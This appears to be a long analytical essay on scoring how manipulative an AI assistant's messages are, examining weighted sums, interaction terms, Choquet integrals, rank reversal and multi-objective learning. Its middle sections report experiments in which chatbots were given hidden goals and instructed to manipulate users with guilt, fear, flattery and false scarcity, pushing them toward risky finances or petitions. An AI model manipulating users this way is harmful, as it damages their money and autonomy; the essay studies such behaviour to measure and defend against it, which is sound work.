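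This is a good objection to many intuitive examples, including the table above, which unrealistically gives the shown fee and the hidden fee the same harm. It doesn't apply to a comparison between two customers who lose the same amount, where one saw the fee and paid it anyway and the other never knew about it. Most people would probably say the second has the greater complaint, although the harm is equal. But the argument against adding also requires that secrecy add more to her complaint than it would to a party guest's.

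Someone could deny this by arguing that secrecy always wrongs people to the same degree, and that the guest overlooks the wrong because she enjoys the party. Akbulut and colleagues give this view some support, since they hold that manipulation always does process harm, whether or not the person's interests suffer. If covertness measures that kind of wrong, adding a fixed amount to the score for it is reasonable. This view is harder to believe in the case of the party, since most guests would have agreed to the secret if anyone could have asked them without spoiling it. An evaluator could also reply that the assistant's covertness towards the guest isn't manipulation, but would then have to decide what counts as manipulation before calculating the score.

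### Redefining the ratings

Another response keeps the sum but changes what is added. Brown argues that many supposed counterexamples to additivity add up parts that overlap. His example comes from Kant, who thought that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. No fixed value for happiness fits this view. But "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because each includes the weaker claim that she is virtuous or happy, and adding their values counts that claim twice. If the value of two claims together were always the sum of their separate values, every value would have to be zero, because "she is happy and she is happy" means the same as "she is happy" but would have twice its value.

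Brown shows that if the parts don't overlap, an additive assignment can match almost any set of values for the wholes, including Kant's. He concludes that additivity has little significance when the parts can't exist on their own and only the wholes matter.

Brown's construction doesn't help much if someone wants a simple score, because it has as many basic parts as there are wholes. If every message were either hidden or open, and either harmful or harmless, there would be four kinds of message and four parts, such as "the message is not both hidden and harmful". The evaluator might as well give each kind of message a score directly instead of adding up parts.

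A more modest redefinition is useful, though. The evaluator could split harm into harm that the user couldn't see coming (covertness × harm) and harm that she could see coming ((1 − covertness) × harm). Suppose unseen harm gets a weight of 0.60 and seen harm gets 0.42. Their contribution to the score is

0.60 × covertness × harm + 0.42 × (1 − covertness) × harm,

which simplifies to

0.42 × harm + 0.18 × covertness × harm.

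The product at the end is called an interaction term. It makes covertness add more to the score when harm is higher and nothing when harm is zero. If incentive and intent keep their weights of 0.2 each, the secret party and the announced party both score 0.2, while hiding the ruinous fee raises its score from about 0.55 to 0.67.

The exchange rate was 1 for both messages under M, but now it varies. For message B, the silent reordering that does almost no harm, a small drop in covertness makes up for a rise in harm about 0.03 times as large. For the hidden fee, the rise is about 0.25 times as large.

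### Weights for combinations

The Choquet integral is a more general way to keep a single score. It gives a weight to every combination of dimensions as well as to each dimension alone. For covertness and harm, an evaluator could set the weights to 0 for covertness alone, 0.7 for harm alone and 1 for both together.

To score message A, with covertness of 0.05 and harm of 0.9, she starts with the level that both ratings reach, 0.05, which has the full weight of 1. Harm exceeds that level by 0.85, and this excess has a weight of 0.7. The result is 0.05 + 0.595 = 0.645. For message B, both ratings reach 0.1, and the remaining 0.85 of covertness has a weight of 0, so the result is 0.1. If the weights for covertness alone and harm alone added up to the weight for both, this procedure would give the same result as an ordinary weighted sum.

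The next table multiplies this result by 0.6, the combined weight of covertness and harm in M, and adds the usual 0.2 for incentive and intent.

| Message | M | With the interaction term | With the Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open push into a ruinous fund | 0.485 (passes) | 0.586 (flagged) | 0.587 (flagged) |
| B: silent reordering at almost no cost | 0.515 (flagged) | 0.259 (passes) | 0.26 (passes) |
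| C: middling on both | 0.47 (passes) | 0.425 (passes) | 0.47 (passes) |
| D: fairly high on both | 0.56 (flagged) | 0.517 (flagged) | 0.56 (flagged) |

Both methods give the verdicts that a bank would want, but so did the plain sum with the weights of 0.15 and 0.45 that the committee's swap produced, without any extra terms. The extra terms improve on the plain sum only in cases like the party, where the plain sum still adds 0.12 for keeping the secret.

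They also take more work to set up. M requires three numbers, because the fourth weight is whatever brings the total to 1. Adding an interaction term for each pair of dimensions raises that to nine. A full Choquet integral for four dimensions needs 14, one for every combination of dimensions except the empty set and the full set. A committee that finds three swaps tiring is unlikely to give 14 careful answers. An evaluator could estimate the numbers from data instead, but would need many rated messages, including rare combinations such as high harm with no covertness.

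The Choquet integral also requires 0.45 on covertness to mean the same level of seriousness as 0.45 on harm, because the calculation depends on which rating is higher. That is hard to establish for two such different things. Adding a dimension to a combination also can't reduce the combination's weight, so a higher rating can never lower the score. The secret party can therefore be scored as innocent, but its secrecy can't lower its score.

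### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Interaction terms still let harm make up for missing covertness. The interaction score flags message A almost entirely because of its harm. If covertness is necessary for manipulation, that is a mistake, because no amount of harm could turn open influence into manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be covert. According to Carroll and colleagues, the three define it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting her vulnerabilities. Their reason concerns autonomy, since someone who doesn't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it, whereas someone under open pressure is at least aware of it.

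Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to tying manipulation closely to covertness. When a mother sighs that she will just spend the holidays alone, everyone can see what she is doing. Franklin and colleagues accept that such cases are a problem. They expect more covertness to produce more manipulation on average and think it works well as a proxy, but they warn that relying on it can backfire. The philosopher Michael Klenk goes further in a 2022 article whose title calls online manipulation "sometimes hidden, always careless". On his view, the manipulator's fault is carelessness about whether the influence gives people good reasons, and hiding the influence is only one way to be careless.

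The two sides may be closer than they look, because it isn't clear what has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be ignorant of a system's decision procedure, its training or even its existence, and that it is unclear which of these should matter. Franklin and colleagues endorse a broad definition of subliminal influence that covers people who are unaware of the attempt, of how it works or of its effects on their decisions. A son who recognizes his mother's guilt trip may still underestimate how much it affects him, in which case part of the influence is hidden from him by the broad definition.

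For message A, these views lead to different results.

If covertness is necessary, A is hardly manipulation and M correctly passes it, but A's score is only 0.015 below the threshold. If the fund's harm had been 0.95 instead of 0.9, M would have flagged the message even though it was just as open. A completely open message with the maximum harm also reaches the threshold.

If covertness isn't necessary, A could well be manipulation, especially if the pressure relies on guilt or fear. There is then no good reason for M to give it a lower score for being open. If its harm were the same but its covertness were 0.95, A would total 0.755, so its openness lowers its score by 0.27.

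If covertness includes hidden effects, the rating of 0.05 might be too low. Suppose the user sees the pressure but doesn't realize how much it has changed her mind. If the evaluator therefore raises covertness to 0.4, A's total becomes 0.59 and M flags it.

An evaluator can make a dimension necessary in a weighted sum, but the result is clumsy. Without covertness, the other three dimensions can add at most 0.7 to M, so a threshold above 0.7 would prevent any fully open message from being flagged. Harm has the same weight as covertness, so it would become necessary too, and the evaluator would not flag any of the four savings messages, including D. The evaluator could instead keep the threshold at 0.5 and give covertness a weight of 0.51. An open message could then never reach the threshold, but one with a covertness rating of 0.02 could if its other ratings were at their maximum. Rules that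 multiply the ratings or take the lowest one express necessity more directly.

### Do more manipulative messages change more minds?

If covert messages were nearly always harmful and open ones nearly always harmless, these disagreements would rarely affect a verdict. How often each combination of covertness and harm occurs is a question for experiments, separate from preferential independence, which concerns how people value the combinations.

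Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro, working towards a hidden goal, with information cards. One group talked to a version instructed to manipulate, and another talked to a version told not to deceive anyone or make things up. Participants rated their view of a question from 0 to 100 before and after, then decided whether to act on it.

In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to see an adviser and whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

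The table gives odds ratios relative to the control group, which saw the cards. A ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high as in the control group, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Each cell gives the figure for the model instructed to manipulate, then the figure for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
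| View switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model was most persuasive about finance. In those studies, 65% of the people who started on the other side switched when the model had instructions to manipulate, 62% when it had only the goal, and 35% after reading the cards. In health, the model with only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. That may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive.

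The policy studies are the most useful here because they are the only ones where researchers counted cues. A language model checked each response for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the model given only a goal. Yet the two conditions didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

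The direction of the correlation also varied by cue. People were less likely to change their minds or act in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their minds where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations aren't corrected for the number of tests, and causation could run the other way, since a model might appeal to fear when people are already resisting.

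Counting cues as a sign of damage would therefore have given these conversations the wrong scores. But the study doesn't show that covertness and harm are unrelated. The cues aren't ratings of covertness, and appeals to guilt are often open. The model's goal was hidden in both groups, so comparing them can't show what effect hiding it had. For ethical reasons, the study also avoided real harm and used a change of mind about a petition as a stand-in. The study does support measuring harm directly, because the manner of a message is a poor guide to its effect.

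### Does openness deserve a discount?

M gives message A a lower score because it is open. One possible reason is that people can protect themselves from influence they can see. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* by having 488 people in the US ask a manipulative chatbot for advice.

Participants rated how true they thought several statements were, from 0 to 100, and chose a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity. For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled the replies that used a tactic, and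 participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

The people without DISARM moved an average of 15.30 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.30 points, a reduction of 78%. After allowing for differences between topics, Smith and colleagues estimated the effect at 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3.

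This is strong evidence that exposing manipulation can weaken it, at least within a single conversation. The effect didn't require constant resistance. About 40% of the messages from participants with DISARM showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives. Belief changes in this group had a standard deviation of 22.59 points, so some people's beliefs still changed a lot.

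Whether the result justifies M's discount depends on how the evaluator rates harm. If she rates the harm that happened, or the harm she expects after allowing for the user's defences, any protection from openness has already lowered her rating. Message A has a harm rating of 0.9 even though it is open. Taking off more points for openness would count the same protection twice.

A discount makes more sense if the harm rating describes what would happen if the user did as the assistant wanted, because openness makes her less likely to do it. But the natural calculation is to multiply the harm by the chance that it happens, whereas M subtracts a fixed amount however large the harm is. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure cuts the chance of harm by the same 78%. Expected harm would fall by about 0.70 for a message with harm of 0.9, and by about 0.08 for a message with harm of 0.1. This is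 a reason to add an interaction term, but Smith and colleagues didn't test whether disclosure works better when more is at stake.

The kind of openness matters too. In the experiment, a separate interface named the tactics and explained how they worked, which it could do accurately because it had access to the chatbot's plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, their automatic classifier hardly agreed with human annotators. Message A is open only in that the user can see the assistant pushing her. No independent source warns her about the pressure or explains how it affects her judgement.

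Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired. In some of those studies, people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, and others recognized manipulation without changing what they did. Similarly, the user in message A may see exactly what the assistant wants and still move her savings.

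## Rankings that no set of weights can put right

The committee's swap fixed the verdicts on messages A and B by giving harm three times the weight of covertness. But some reasonable orderings of the savings messages are impossible under any weights. If the evaluator also rescales the ratings for each batch, adding one message can reverse the order of two others.

### Orderings that a sum can't produce

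Suppose an evaluator thinks that covertness and harm are worst in combination. She considers message A, the open push into a ruinous fund, to be bullying, and message B, the silent reordering, to be a nearly harmless trick. Message C is only moderately covert and moderately harmful, but because it combines the two, she wants it to score higher than both A and B.

Let w be covertness's share of the weight that covertness and harm have between them, so that harm's share is 1 − w. Incentive and intent are the same for every message and don't affect the order. C rates 0.45 on both dimensions, so together they give it 0.45 whatever w is. C scores higher than A if

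0.45 > 0.05w + 0.9(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.53.

It scores higher than B if

0.45 > 0.95w + 0.1(1 − w), which requires w to be below 0.41.

No number is both above 0.53 and below 0.41, so every choice of weights puts at least one of A and B above C.

A shorter proof uses averages. A and B average 0.5 on both covertness and harm, and C scores lower than that on each. So with any positive weights, the average of A's and B's totals is higher than C's total, which means at least one of A and B must score higher than C.

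Moving the verdict threshold can't help her either, because she can't flag C without also flagging A or B. If A and B both pass, their average total is below the threshold, and C's total is lower still.

Another evaluator might worry most about extremes, because near-total secrecy leaves the user no chance to object and a near-total loss leaves her no way to recover. Message D rates 0.6 on both dimensions, so the user has some chance of noticing and would keep some of her money. This evaluator therefore wants both A and B to score higher than D. A does so only if w is below 0.35, and B only if w is above 0.59, so again no weight works. D rates higher than the average of A and B on both dimensions, so its total is always higher than the average of their totals.

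Both evaluators think a message is worse when it is more covert or more harmful. They disagree only about how covertness and harm combine, and a weighted sum can't represent either view, whatever the weights.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone holds those views. The first evaluator's ordering makes sense if the score is meant to identify manipulation and manipulation requires both ingredients. A bank that wants to know how bad a message is would put A above C, and many sets of weights do that. The interaction term and the Choquet integral also leave A above C. Multiplying covertness by harm produces the first evaluator's ordering, with scores of about 0.20 for C, 0.10 for B and 0.05 for A.

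### Straight lines and dents

The problem is easier to see on a graph with covertness along the bottom and harm up the side. A is near the top left corner, B is near the bottom right, and C and D are between them. All points with the same total lie on a downward-sloping straight line, and the ratio of the weights determines its slope.

The highest-scoring message is the first one this line touches as it slides from beyond the top right corner towards the bottom left, keeping the same slope. Changing the weights changes the slope, but the line stays straight. If the batch contains only A, B and C, the line always reaches A or B before C, because C lies below the straight segment joining A and B.

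Within this batch, C is on the frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every dimension, because neither A nor B beats it on both. But C is an unsupported option because it sits in a dent in the frontier, where no set of weights can rank it first. If D joins the batch, C is no longer on the frontier, since D is higher on both dimensions. The first evaluator's complaint remains, because she still can't rank C above both A and B.

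Billaut, Bouyssou and Vincke (2009), in *Should you believe in the Shanghai ranking?*, give an example with three options scored on two criteria, where higher scores are better. The options score 5 and 19, 20 and 4, and 11 and 11. If these were exam marks out of 20, many teachers would put the student with two 11s first. No set of weights can do this, because the first exam would need more than 4/7 of the weight to put her ahead of the student with 5 and 19, but less than 7/16 to put her ahead of the student with 20 and 4.

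They argue that a good method should be able to rank any option on the frontier first, given suitable settings. This is a demanding requirement, and an evaluator who would never want the balanced option first loses nothing by using a sum. But a committee usually chooses its weights before it sees the messages, so it may not discover that a sum can't produce its preferred ordering until a message like C arrives.

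The same thing happens when a developer looks for the lowest total. Suppose she has three versions of an assistant, which always send A, B and D respectively. The line now starts at the bottom left and slides outwards, and it always reaches A or B before D. No weights give the third version the lowest total, although neither of the others is better on both dimensions. Engineers have long had this difficulty when minimizing several objectives at once. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why varying the weights reaches every part of the frontier only if the frontier is convex, meaning it has no dents.

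With four dimensions, a flat surface replaces the line, and dents are harder to see. A message is in a dent if some mix of other messages is higher on every dimension. The mix never needs more than four messages, and a computer can search for one with linear programming. An evaluator could run this check on a sample of messages before deciding to use a weighted sum.

### Bending the scales

No set of weights can satisfy both evaluators, but rescaling the ratings can. This table weights covertness and harm equally and shows the sum of their ratings, the sum of the square roots of those ratings, and the sum of their squares.

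| Message | Sum of ratings | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open push into a ruinous fund | 0.95 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| B: silent reordering at almost no cost | 1.05 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| C: middling on both | 0.90 | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| D: fairly high on both | 1.20 | 1.55 | 0.72 |

Taking the square roots of the dimension scores ranks C above A and B, as the first evaluator wants, and squaring them ranks A and B above D, as the second wants. On the original graph, the lines of equal score become curves, which can reach into a dent.

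Each new scale also commits the evaluator to a way of counting harm that she may not accept, even if she wants C above A and B. With square roots, the first tenth of the harm scale, from 0 to 0.1, adds about six times as much to the score as the last tenth, from 0.9 to 1. That is a strange way to treat savings, since the last tenth could be the user's emergency fund. With squares, the last tenth adds 19 times as much as the first.

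Bouyssou and colleagues find the right curve through an imagined interview with Thierry, the student choosing a used sports car. The interviewer asks how much faster a car would have to be to justify an extra €1,000. Thierry wants an improvement of 0.3 seconds on a car that takes 29.5 seconds to cover a kilometre. The interviewer repeats the question from each new time, and at 28.9 seconds Thierry asks for only 0.2 seconds. Each improvement is worth the same €1,000 to him, so the interviewer can give them equal lengths on a new scale and add ratings on that scale.

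A committee could do the same for covertness by saying, for several starting levels, how large a drop in covertness would make up for a fixed rise in harm. Bouyssou and colleagues warn that these questions are hard to answer and that a different starting point may produce a different curve. They suggest building the curve again against another criterion and checking whether the two agree.

### When a third message reverses the order

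Dents can appear even when every scale is fixed. Rank reversal is a separate fault that arises when the scales depend on which options are in the batch.

Suppose an evaluator rates harm by dividing each user's loss by the largest loss in the batch, then adds covertness and harm with equal weight. Message P has a covertness of 0.5 and costs the user $400. Message Q has a covertness of 0.2 and costs the user $800. Later, message R joins the batch with a loss of $4,000.

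| Batch | P's harm | P's total | Q's harm | Q's total | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Q |
| P, Q and R | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | P |

P and Q haven't changed, but their order has reversed. If L is the largest loss in the batch, Q's total minus P's is 400/L − 0.3, so Q ranks worse when L is below about $1,333 and P ranks worse above that. The weight on harm stayed the same, but R's loss made each dollar count for a fifth as much on the harm scale.

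If Q had been worse on both dimensions, no new message could have reversed the order, because dividing two losses on the same dimension by a larger number never changes which is greater. The fault affects only pairs in which one message is worse on covertness and the other on harm, which are the pairs an evaluator needs a score to rank.

Other ways of scaling a batch have the same weakness. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular decision method that Thomas Saaty developed, originally scaled the options' ratings on each criterion to add up to 1. In *The Impact of Aggregating Benefit and Cost Criteria in Four MCDA Methods*, Triantaphyllou and Baig (2004) recount that Belton and Gear found an abnormal ranking with this method in 1983. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the largest rating instead, and Saaty accepted their version after a heated debate.

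If harm is each message's share of the batch's total loss, Q is slightly worse than P, at 0.87 against 0.83. Adding an exact copy of P reduces their shares and reverses the order, to 0.70 for Q and 0.75 for P. The newer version avoids this by dividing by the largest loss, because a copy of P can't set a new maximum. R can still set one, so the newer version only reduces the number of messages that can reverse a ranking.

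Some evaluators rescale each dimension so that the lowest rating in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a batch contains two messages, and each is worse than the other on one of two dimensions, each message scores 1 on one dimension and 0 on the other. With equal weights they tie, even if one costs the user $10 and the other $10,000 and their covertness differs by only 0.01.

Removing options can also reverse a ranking. Bouyssou and colleagues scored Thierry's 14 cars on cost, acceleration, pick-up, brakes and road-holding, dividing each figure by the largest on its criterion. The Nissan Sunny came first, followed by the Peugeot 309 GTI 16V, the car Thierry chose. When they repeated the calculation with the same weights but only the four cars on his shortlist, the Peugeot came first. This was mainly because the Renault 19, which had the best road-holding, was not on the shortlist.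 The road-holding figures were therefore divided by a smaller number, which made the Peugeot's advantage over the Nissan count for more. The two cars had almost tied, though, so the reversal would hardly have mattered to a buyer.

A third option can sometimes be a good reason to change one's mind about the first two. The evaluator might learn from R that the assistant's customers have thousands of dollars to lose, so the $400 difference between P and Q could matter less than she thought. But she would then be using R as evidence of the customers' wealth. She could instead record their wealth and rate each loss as a share of it, and the order of P and Q would no longer depend on the other messages in the batch.

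Fixing the scales in advance prevents these reversals, and Bouyssou and colleagues suggest dividing by the worst acceptable value on each criterion. The evaluator still has to decide what that value is, and an imprecise choice can also make the ranking unstable. Q would be slightly worse than P if she fixed the reference loss at $1,300, but slightly better at $1,400. She would at least be making this choice openly, and adding a new message wouldn't change it.

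### The Shanghai university ranking

Billaut and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the Academic Ranking of World Universities (the Shanghai ranking). A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first published it in 2003, and it soon began to influence government policy. Billaut and colleagues mention a French minister whose president had asked her to get two institutions into the world's top 20.

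The 2008 edition they studied gives each university a weighted sum of six ratings. Alumni who won Nobel prizes or Fields medals (a top award in mathematics) have a weight of 10%, as does output per member of staff. The other four ratings, weighted 20% each, cover staff who won those prizes, highly cited researchers, papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and papers in a large index of journals. On each rating, the best university gets 100 and the others get a percentage of its result. The weights stay the same even though the best result can change every year.

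To show what can go wrong, Billaut and colleagues invented eight universities and rated them on two criteria with equal weights. The leader, which stands for Harvard, is best on both. They then recalculated after raising the leader's result on criterion 2 from 500 to 700 and changing nothing else.

| University | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2,000 | 500, then 700 | 100 | 100 |
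| 1 | 160 | 435 | 47.5 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 400 | 370 | 47.0 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 640 | 305 | 46.5 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 880 | 240 | 46.0 | 39.1 |
| 5 | 1,120 | 175 | 45.5 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 1,360 | 110 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 45 | 44.5 | 43.2 |

The order of the other seven universities reverses. Each one has 240 more on criterion 1 than the one above it in the table, which adds 12 points before weighting. It also has 65 less on criterion 2, which takes away 13 points when the leader has 500 but only 9.3 when the leader has 700. The order would reverse as soon as the leader's result on criterion 2 passed about 542, an improvement of just over 8%.

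This has the same cause as rank reversal, but it isn't quite the same thing, because no university joins or leaves. It also gives universities a strange incentive, since one that is weak on a criterion benefits when the best university pulls further ahead on it and the criterion counts for less. University 1 could even raise its result on criterion 2 from 435 to 440 in the year the leader improved and still fall from second place to last.

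Companies could use the same trick in a comparison of AI models that scaled harm scores relative to the worst model. A company whose model was open but harmful could add a disastrous model to the comparison to make its own look better against rivals that were more covert but less harmful.

Billaut and colleagues admit that they chose the numbers in their example with care. It proves that the method can go wrong, but it doesn't show that real universities have changed places for this reason. The ranking's creators don't publish their raw data, so outsiders can't easily check. Billaut and colleagues reject the possible defence that universities differ so much that any weights would give the same order, because scores outside the top 100 are very close together. They also point out that keeping the same scale every year would easily fix this fault, although it would leave the problem of unsupported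 options.

### What if an assistant can mix its behaviour?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a good reply to the problem of unsupported options. An assistant can send different messages to different users. If it sends A to half of them and B to the other half, its average covertness and average harm are both 0.5.

An assistant that always sends C averages 0.45 on both dimensions. If only averages matter, it is less manipulative than the one that mixes A and B, so it is correct that no weighted sum ranks it worst. By the same reasoning, the developer loses nothing by being unable to select the version that always sends D, because it averages 0.6 on both dimensions and she should prefer the mix of A and B. On the graph, mixing A and B in different proportions produces every point on the straight segment between them, which fills in the dent.

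Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for systems that make a series of decisions. They study policies, rules that set the probability of each action in each situation. Every action earns several rewards, and later rewards count for less. If a policy takes one action with probability p and another with 1 − p, its average rewards from that decision lie on the line between the two actions' rewards. The harder part is to show that dents don't reappear when one decision affects which situations come next.

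Lu and colleagues show that if there are finitely many situations and actions, every policy on the frontier is optimal under some set of weights, although some of the weights may be zero. For more than a decade, many researchers had thought that weighted sums would miss some good policies, because they believed the achievable averages could have an irregular shape if a policy had to use the same probabilities whenever it met the same situation.

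*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar shape for costs averaged over the long run. The frontier lies on the surface of a solid with flat faces. Each corner is a policy that never randomizes, and every other point on the frontier is a mix of corners. If a system can't randomize, the frontier may have dents again. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes a proof that weighted sums can find the whole frontier, but only for a class of policies that allows randomizing.

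In practice, a developer may struggle to reach the mixes by choosing weights. Suppose an assistant can send only A, B or D, and she wants the lowest average total. If covertness has 47% of the weight it shares with harm, the best policy is to send B every time, but at 47.1% it is to send A every time. At some point in between, every mix of A and B has the same total, so she has no reason based on the score to prefer a half-and-half mix to any other. Lu and colleagues explain that this is typical, because almost all weights lead to a corner, which here means always sending the same message.

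They add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which rounds off the corners so that a small change in the weights changes the policy only slightly. On four tasks with simulated robots, their method did better than earlier algorithms based on weighted sums. Too large a bonus made performance worse because the system then optimised for the bonus at the expense of the original rewards.

### Why averages don't settle single messages

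The proofs are about policies, but a platform that screens messages must judge them one at a time. Under a half-and-half mix of A and B, each user still receives only one of the two messages. One user gets the push into the ruinous fund and another gets the reordered list, and the first loses just as much even though the second loses almost nothing. Knowing that some other assistant has worse averages doesn't help an evaluator who wants to stop C while letting A and B through.

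Averages may be good enough when each user receives many messages with small effects. If an assistant sometimes costs a user a dollar and sometimes saves her one, she can reasonably care about the total over a year, but she can't average out the loss of all her savings. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the related criticism that existing training methods ignore preferences about how results are spread around the average. They consider such preferences particularly important in applications such as self-driving cars, and they extend the idea of a frontier to whole distributions of results.

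The reply also has a problem as a defence of policies. Average covertness and average harm capture everything that matters only if each message's badness is a weighted sum of the two, which the first evaluator denies. If she measures badness by multiplying covertness by harm, the assistant that always sends C has an average badness of about 0.20, and the one that mixes A and B has an average of 0.07. She considers the first assistant much worse, even though its average covertness and average harm are both lower.

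She could repair the reply by rating covertness × harm as a third dimension and including it in the average. Some weights would then rank the assistant that always sends C as the worst. But the extra rating also puts message C above A and B when she judges them one at a time, so she wouldn't need the argument about mixing.

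## Evidence that simple weighted sums judge well

A scoring method can get some cases wrong and still do better than whatever would replace it. An evaluator who gave up M might instead ask someone to read each message and give an overall verdict. Psychologists have compared weighted sums with that kind of judgement since the 1950s, and the sums have nearly always done better, even when their weights were badly chosen.

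### Equal weights against human judges

Dawes (1979) reviewed this research in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are fitted to known outcomes, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or chance. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had compared both kinds with human judges on five tasks from earlier studies.

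In the first task, 29 clinical psychologists looked at 11 personality test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and predicted whether the later diagnosis would be psychosis or neurosis. In the second and third, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, including aptitude tests and ratings by peers. The fourth compared an admissions committee's ratings of applicants with professors' ratings of the same people years later. In the fifth, a laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness.

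The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The second column of figures is for a weighted sum that imitates the judges, with weights derived from their predictions.

| Task | Judges | Sum imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
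| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task. They fixed only the direction of each variable, so that a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. On average, sums with these random weights did as well as the judges on the ellipses task and better on the other four. Sums with equal weights did better than the judges on all five.

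Equal weights even predicted grades and professors' ratings better than fitted weights did. Fitted weights did better on the psychiatric patients, where there were far more cases to fit them to. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each variable, which would mean 60 to 80 messages for M's four dimensions. Daniel Kahneman later wrote that equal weights are "likely to be just as accurate" on new cases (quoted in Cook 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*). In Dawes's table, whether they are as accurate seems to depend on how much data there is.

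An evaluator of manipulation has no agreed measure of how manipulative a message really was, so she has nothing to fit the weights to. Dawes discusses a similar case, in which admissions committees would like to predict a student's professional fulfilment decades later, which nobody can measure at the time. He suggests adding up measures that probably rise with fulfilment, since the only alternative is unaided intuition.

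These results show that sums predict better than judges, but on the four tasks about real people, equal weights explained only 12% to 36% of the variance in outcomes. The admissions comparison is also weak evidence about the judges, since only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings on a usable scale.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Dawes thinks people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of their feature ratings did predict survival. By analogy, an evaluator should ask people to rate covertness and harm separately, then combine the ratings with a formula.

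The formula always combines the ratings in the same way, whereas the previous case may influence a person's judgment. This may be why sums that imitated the judges did better than the judges did.

Adding also reduces random error. Suppose each of M's four ratings has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the error in the total is then

0.2 × √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.10,

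which is about half the error in a single rating. Four equal weights of 0.25 would give almost the same figure. The errors partly cancel, while anything the ratings have in common accumulates.

Dawes gives a formula for the benefit. If n standardized ratings each have a correlation of c with the outcome and r with one another, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

c × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)).

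If four ratings each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their total correlates at 0.47 with the outcome. If they correlated at 0.9 with one another, the total would reach only 0.31, because the ratings would mostly repeat the same information.

This benefit depends on the errors being independent. If one language model produces all four ratings, a bias against a message may make all of them too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the error in M's total would be about 0.16 instead of 0.10.

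The weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same ratings usually agree. Dawes points out that if two ratings, X and Y, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though each total emphasizes a different rating. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because predictions get only slightly worse as the weights move away from the best ones.

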